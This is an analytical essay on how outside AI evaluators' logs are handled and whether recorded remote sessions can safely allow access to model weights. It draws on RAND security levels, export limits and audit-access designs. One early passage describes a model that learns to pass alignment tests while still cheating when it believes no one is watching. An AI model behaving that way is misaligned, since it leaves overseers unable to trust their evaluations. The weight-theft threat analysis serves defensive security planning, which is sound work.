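An AI company has a stake in what evaluators conclude about its models, whereas a TRE operator usually has no stake in what a researcher discovers about, for example, heart drugs. If the evaluators work on the AI company's computers, the company may also hold a record of every question they asked, test they abandoned and draft they wrote.

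The company could use that record to prepare for the next evaluation. For example, an evaluator might use 200 invented situations to test whether a model cheats when it believes nobody is watching. If developers see those situations and train a later model on them, that model could pass the same test while still cheating in situations it has not seen. This can happen by accident if transcripts end up in training data. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or merely taught it to do well on alignment tests.

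A log could also expose employees who speak to evaluators in confidence. A screen recording might show a message from an engineer who doubts a safety claim, and even an access log could reveal which document the evaluator opened after a private conversation. An engineer who expects managers to see this may stay silent. The company could search months of recordings for a minor rule violation and use it to discredit a critical report or remove its author.

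AI companies have good reasons to keep some record of what outside evaluators do. Evaluators can make mistakes, and a thief could take over an evaluator's account. A log could also protect an honest evaluator whom the company suspects of a leak. Security is a much stronger reason to record which files an evaluator opened and what data left the environment than to read the evaluator's draft conclusions.

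Some safeguards already address other conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot and can take a dispute directly to the board committee. It will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. None of Transluce's announced terms restricts how OpenAI uses logs of Transluce's work, although an assessor who learned of misuse could complain to the committee.

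Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge their work. This would reduce the need to rely on a company's log. But evaluators also withhold some things. METR published a description of its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code. If evaluators work on a company's computer, a full session recording would contain their prompts and code, so the company could know more about how they worked than any independent scientist.

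A contract could let the company's security staff read evaluators' logs only to investigate a suspected breach, bar its model developers from reading them, and require the company to tell evaluators whenever someone opens a log. An outside body could hold the key needed to open any screen recordings. For remote tests, a company can also agree not to keep prompts, as OpenAI has done for some business customers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their independence. That independence depends partly on who may read the logs of their work.

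## Whether recorded sessions could justify remote work on model weights

An AI company could let outside researchers work on its model weights from their own offices and record everything they do there. None of the published terms for outside evaluators describes such an arrangement. One way to judge the idea is to write it as an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and tests each of them. The large claim is that a vetted outsider can safely work on the weights remotely because the company records the session. It depends on four smaller claims:

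- The record is complete.
- A person or program reads it soon enough to act.
- The reader can tell misuse from research.
- The company responds before the weights have left, or the prospect of a response deters the thief.

If one of these is false, the recording may still help investigators afterwards, but it is a poor reason to grant the access.

### How weights differ from patient records

TRE operators' experience applies only partly to AI companies, because weights are far larger than patient records and attract different thieves.

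| | Confidential records about people | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a small leak | Can be serious, since one row may expose a person | Probably slight |
| Harm from a full copy | Exposes everyone in the dataset | Lets the thief run and alter the model |
| Size | A few kilobytes for one person | About 1 TB for a large model |
| Can anyone undo a leak? | No, though takedown notices can limit its spread | No, and the company cannot switch off the stolen copy |
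| Likely thief | A curious or careless researcher, or someone selling data | A state, a competitor or a criminal group, perhaps using a researcher's account |
| Legitimate outputs | Tables and graphs that staff can read | Activations, gradients and altered models |

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally while it processes text. Gradients measure how a slight change to each weight would affect the model's error.

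The best argument for allowing remote work on model weights is that the files are large. Monitoring that misses small transfers might therefore be good enough for weights, though it is inadequate for patient records. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), said it was unclear whether 1 per cent of a model's weights would be useful to anyone, but warned that this could change.

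However, a thief might not need the whole file. According to RAND, a copy that keeps only 4 bits of each weight could still perform well. Many models also consist of partly separate networks, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

The likely thieves are also more capable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names states and competitors as the main threats for model theft. The report, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It also lists stolen credentials as a risk, along with accounts that stay active after a researcher's project ends.

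In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Vetting the recipients was not enough to prevent the leak. But the researchers had received their own copies, so the case does not show what would happen if the weights had stayed on Meta's servers.

A remote desktop would also expose information much smaller than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), discusses the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better. These can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. They are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

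An outsider who works on the weights may see code, file names and notes that reveal such techniques, and a limit on exports cannot stop the outsider from remembering them. A TRE has the same problem when its researchers can read patients' records on screen. The AI company would have to keep unrelated code and documents off the desktop.

### Would the record be complete?

Research on model weights consists mostly of running programs, so a company could record it fairly well by keeping a copy of the code and logging which files each program opened and how much data it sent out. Screen video would add less, because a program may run for ten hours after the researcher has closed the desktop.

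RAND describes how to protect such logs. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. SL1 includes a log of which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, the company records every sensitive interaction in a store that nobody can edit. At SL4, hardware protects the logs, for example through a one-way link to a separate network.

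The company would also have to decide what happens if the recorder fails. Citrix's software lets the session continue, which is suitable for ordinary office work. When researchers are working on model weights, the desktop and any running programs should probably stop until the recorder works again. This would sometimes ruin a long experiment, but if the session continued unrecorded, the company could not claim that the record was complete.

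With these precautions, the company could keep a nearly complete record of what an account did on its servers, but it could not tell from that record who was using the account from another city or whether someone was photographing the screen.

### Would anyone read it in time?

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, so the file is 1 TB. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes about 22 hours. If the company lets only 1 GB leave each day, copying it takes 1,000 days. The table also shows the smaller amounts that RAND advises companies to consider.

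| Amount the thief needs | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file, 1 TB | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| A 4-bit copy, 500 GB | 11 hours | 500 days |
| A tenth of the file, 100 GB | 2.2 hours | 100 days |

At 100 megabits per second, copying the model would take 22 hours, so a weekly log review would come too late. If the copying began at a random hour, the chance of a review falling within those 22 hours would be 22 ÷ 168, or about 13 per cent. Even if one did, part of the model would already have been copied out.

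At 1 GB a day, the thief would have at most 7 GB by the first weekly review, or 0.7 per cent of the file. Even a poor reviewer, with a 10 per cent chance of detecting the theft at each review, would have a 77 per cent chance of detecting it over the 14 reviews in 100 days (1 − 0.9<sup>14</sup>). This assumes the reviews are independent, which is optimistic, because a transfer that resembles ordinary work could fool the reviewer every week.

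The export limit provides most of the protection in the slower case. It would delay a full copy for 1,000 days even if nobody read the logs, whereas a perfect recording with no export limit might only document the loss. After that long, the model might also be out of date.

RAND suggests several possible limits. One is to let less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights leave each year across all users. Another is to give each approved researcher 1 GB a month and restrict the number of accounts to, for example, 50. The second limit is much looser for a 1 TB model, because 50 researchers using their full allowance could take out 600 GB in a year, or 60 per cent of the file. A company therefore needs to cap the total as well as each person's share.

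Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed considered export limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

A remote desktop makes strict limits on outgoing data harder to apply, because the picture on the researcher's screen is also data leaving the company. One of RAND's examples limits a server to 400 kilobytes of output an hour. Citrix's recordings are nearly exact copies of the screen data, and its planning figure for them is 6 to 10 MB an hour, 15 to 25 times that limit. A company could set a higher limit that includes the picture, or drop the remote desktop and return only text and small files.

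An AI company could afford to review its session records more easily than most TREs could, because it would probably admit far fewer outsiders. If 20 researchers each worked 15 hours a week, they would produce 300 hours of recordings a week. One full-time reviewer could watch all of them at eight times normal speed. Watching every session live, with one staff member per researcher, would take eight full-time staff, which would cost little compared with developing a leading model. The fact that TREs leave logs unread is therefore weak evidence that an AI company could not review its own.

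Software could react faster than either. At 100 megabits per second, a program set to cut the connection after 10 GB would do so in about 13 minutes, when 1 per cent of the file had left. But the program would be counting bytes, which the company can do without recording the session.

### Would a reviewer recognise misuse?

Output checkers at a trusted research environment can see whether a table includes a group of fewer than five patients, but a file of activations contains millions of numbers, with no obvious sign of whether they came from a legitimate experiment.

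Banning the export of weights would not be enough either. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a small subset of weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk, but that some other internal values could let the recipient reconstruct weights. A thief could collect such values through many small requests, so a reviewer has to consider everything a researcher has taken out over months, and perhaps what colleagues on the same project have taken out.

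Honest research can also produce very large files. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer produces 8,000 numbers of two bytes for every word it processes. Saving all these numbers for a text of 1,000 words would take 1.28 GB, more than a researcher's monthly allowance in RAND's example. If the researcher used the company's servers to average the numbers over the 1,000 words and exported only the averages, the file would be 1.28 MB. Requiring researchers to summarise results before export would make unusual transfers much easier to notice, but researchers would lose some freedom to explore the raw numbers later.

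A researcher who retrains a model to test for hidden abilities creates a new set of weights, which may be as large as the original and more dangerous. There is rarely a good reason to export these weights, because the researcher can query the retrained model inside the secure environment and export its answers instead.

Automatic detection would have the same problem with false alarms as in a TRE, because nearly all sessions are legitimate. At SL4, RAND recommends treating every communication that does not match a small set of well-understood uses as an alert. That should work well for a customer-facing service that only answers questions, but in open-ended research it would probably flag many of the most interesting experiments.

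Decoy files could produce fewer false alarms, because an honest researcher has no reason to open one. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use, so that anyone who opens it triggers an alert. However, RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. A thief who never came across the fake copy would not trigger the alert.

### Would the response come before the loss, or deter the thief?

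Recording should deter some outside researchers. They have careers to lose, and the hospital trial suggests that professionals respond when someone contacts them about a specific violation. RAND also recommends deterring disloyal employees by telling staff that the company monitors their work with the weights.

Recording is much less likely to deter a state. RAND asked experts to estimate how likely different attackers were to succeed with each of 38 methods against a technology company with ordinary security. The combined estimate for bribing someone or otherwise winning their cooperation was 60 to 80 per cent for the most capable criminal groups and insiders, and over 80 per cent for the most capable states. The estimates for extortion were the same. These are rough judgements, and success meant only that the method helped with a theft, which might still fail at a later step.

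A researcher whose family is under threat may fear the people making the threat more than being caught through the company's log. A hacker who has stolen the researcher's account has even less to fear, because the log shows the researcher's name. The company has to block thefts like these rather than rely on deterrence, and after one has happened it can do little more than find out how it was done.

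Remote work also gives colleagues fewer chances to notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues who share an office with an outside researcher might notice such behaviour, but they are less likely to if they know the researcher only as an account name.

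A company can respond in time if it makes the researcher wait. At SL3, RAND recommends that security staff review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out. At SL4, it suggests waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have a chance to object. If the company applied the same delay to exports, nothing would leave until a reviewer finished. This would amount to output checking, and the recording would help the checker understand how the researcher produced the file.

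### What outside researchers need

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed giving researchers "minimal sufficient access", meaning only as much as the study needs. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager distinguish between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. A company could then decide which kinds of access to grant for each experiment.

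The National Deep Inference Fabric now offers remote access of this kind, but only to models whose weights are already public, so it has not had to prove that it can keep weights secret. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different forms of access affect the risk of theft as an unanswered research question. In 2026, Hurel and colleagues still found no widely accepted framework that matched types of evaluation to the access they need and the risks they bring.

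Casper and colleagues make the fullest case that auditors need more than a model's answers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. The auditor can find examples of flattery by asking questions, but finding none proves little. If the auditor finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internals, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to match them. Auditors can also use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail.

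Deeper audits do not require a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, this access allows every attack, interpretability and fine-tuning method that is possible with full access. The case for deeper audits therefore supports better interfaces rather than remote access to the files themselves. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to build an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

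*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the value of simple queries because they provide direct evidence of how a system behaves in use, and auditors can use them on any model without knowing how it works inside. The paper also notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. A company could reasonably ask what researchers would learn from the internals before accepting that risk. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests may need only queries, but a test for hidden abilities may need fine-tuning.

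When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of closed models had involved queries and limited documentation. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which is close to the on-site access that Casper and colleagues recommended. According to Hurel and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving outside evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internals where appropriate. The code does not define "sufficient", so a signatory could still deny evaluators access to the weights.

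### Why RAND would restrict the access itself

RAND treats logging as a basic precaution. It recommends recording all sensitive interactions from SL2 upward, but says that SL2 does not protect against insiders. That protection begins at SL3, where RAND adds restrictions on what authorised users can do. Even they may not read the weight files directly, because they could then easily copy them. This is strong evidence that recording alone does not make access safe, although it rests on expert judgement rather than a test.

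At SL3, RAND also suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code under an export limit, 50 work with the weights in an isolated room, and 20 make authorised copies. Limiting these numbers reduces the risk of theft. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of becoming a thief or having their account taken over by one, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 2 per cent with 20 people and 9.5 per cent with 100. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

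At higher security levels, RAND would rule out most remote work by outsiders. Its SL4 measures include a policy of never giving third parties access to the weights. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone, and people do nearly everything in person on an isolated network. RAND does not say whether an embedded evaluator, who is vetted like an employee and uses the company's equipment, would still count as a third party.

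The experts agreed much less about these levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also presents its levels as a guide, not a standard that companies must meet.

Two efforts since 2024 aim at the strictest level, Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies and national security officials, who are developing an SL5 standard. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading companies are at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop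 criminal groups and insiders but not better-resourced attackers. This is one outside estimate, not an audit. If it is right, a company that offered remote access today would lack adequate protection against the states most likely to exploit that access.

### Three designs compared

A company that wants to give outsiders deeper access could offer a recorded remote desktop, let them submit scripts, or bring them into a supervised room. The value of logging depends on which it chooses.

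| | Remote desktop with recording | Scripts only, with readable logs | Supervised room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prevents a full copy | A separate export limit, if there is one | An interface that returns only approved results, and an export limit | No outside connection, and a ban on bringing in or removing devices |
| What logging adds | Reconstruction, some deterrence and material for reviewers | A precise list of requests that staff can check before running them | A second account of events to compare with the supervisor's |
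| Main weakness | Staff must interpret long recordings and cannot see who is at the keyboard | Reviewers may miss what many small results reveal together | Travel and staff costs, and few places |
| Most suitable research | Open-ended exploration | Planned experiments | Exploration that needs direct access to the weights |

Recording matters most on a remote desktop, where researchers can do the widest range of things, but the assurance case is also weakest there. The company has to infer a researcher's intent from a video or a long activity log, and a thief with a stolen account can work from anywhere. RAND warns that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give the user full access to the weights. A company that installed these tools on a remote desktop without limiting that access would be relying on the recording to make up for the missing limits.

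When researchers submit scripts, the log lists exactly what they asked the model to do. Staff can read a script before it runs, so log review can prevent a loss instead of discovering it afterward. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model, to which they have full access, and then submit the code to run on the real one. They also suggest a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a request. The log would help in these disputes by showing which tests the company had refused.

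As on OpenSAFELY, exploratory work is slower, and the mock model might not behave like the real one. Reviewers also need to understand the research well enough to judge the code, and if they work for the company, they see the evaluator's tests in advance.

In a supervised room, the main protection is physical. RAND's version lets engineers run any code on the weights and see unlimited results, as long as the computers have no outside connection and nobody carries devices in or out. Supervisors can also check who is present and whether anyone is taking photographs. Logging still helps because a supervisor watching someone type may not understand what the program does.

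Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear sites. The agency's work shows that inspections of very sensitive facilities can work on a large scale. But studying a model's internals can take months, and few university researchers could spend that long at a company's offices. Local secure rooms like the UK's SafePods would reduce travel and let staff check who was using an account. However, a room connected to distant servers would no longer be isolated and would need an export limit.

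The company can also combine the designs. Researchers could use a recorded remote desktop to explore a small or mock model, whose leak would do little harm, and submit scripts to run on the real weights. The company could reserve the supervised room for the few studies that scripts cannot handle.
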